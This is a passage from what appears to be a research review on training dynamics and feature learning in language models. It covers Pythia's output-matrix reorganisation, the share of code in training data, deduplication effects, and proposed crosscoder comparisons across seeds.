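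A model can learn something before its outputs show it. Ge and colleagues found that early outputs mainly reflect the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and inferred that the model learns little else at that stage. But He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, showed that Pythia's final matrix, which turns hidden states into predictions, reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Around that time, linear probes could already detect from the hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's predictions did not yet reflect it. In small models trained on identical data, raising only the final matrix's learning rate closed this gap sooner. Models trained on different corpora could likewise appear to learn a skill at different times because one corpus trains the final matrix faster.

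### Code, duplicates and a direct test of crowding

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found that they did best on language tasks when code made up 15–25% of their training text. Code might add useful features, strengthen features that language also uses, or displace others, but task scores cannot distinguish these effects.

Deduplication should matter because, in the toy models, repeated examples occupied dimensions that would otherwise have represented features. Pythia's developers trained one set of models on the Pile and a matching set on a version with near-duplicates removed, so comparing the two sets is a convenient way to test this.

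Researchers could train a single crosscoder on a matched pair of these models while both process the same text. This would show which features only one model has and, for features in both, whether their capacities differ. Several pairs with different seeds would be necessary, because a single run per corpus could be an outlier. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, found that training mostly followed the same course across seeds, but a few runs were clear outliers.
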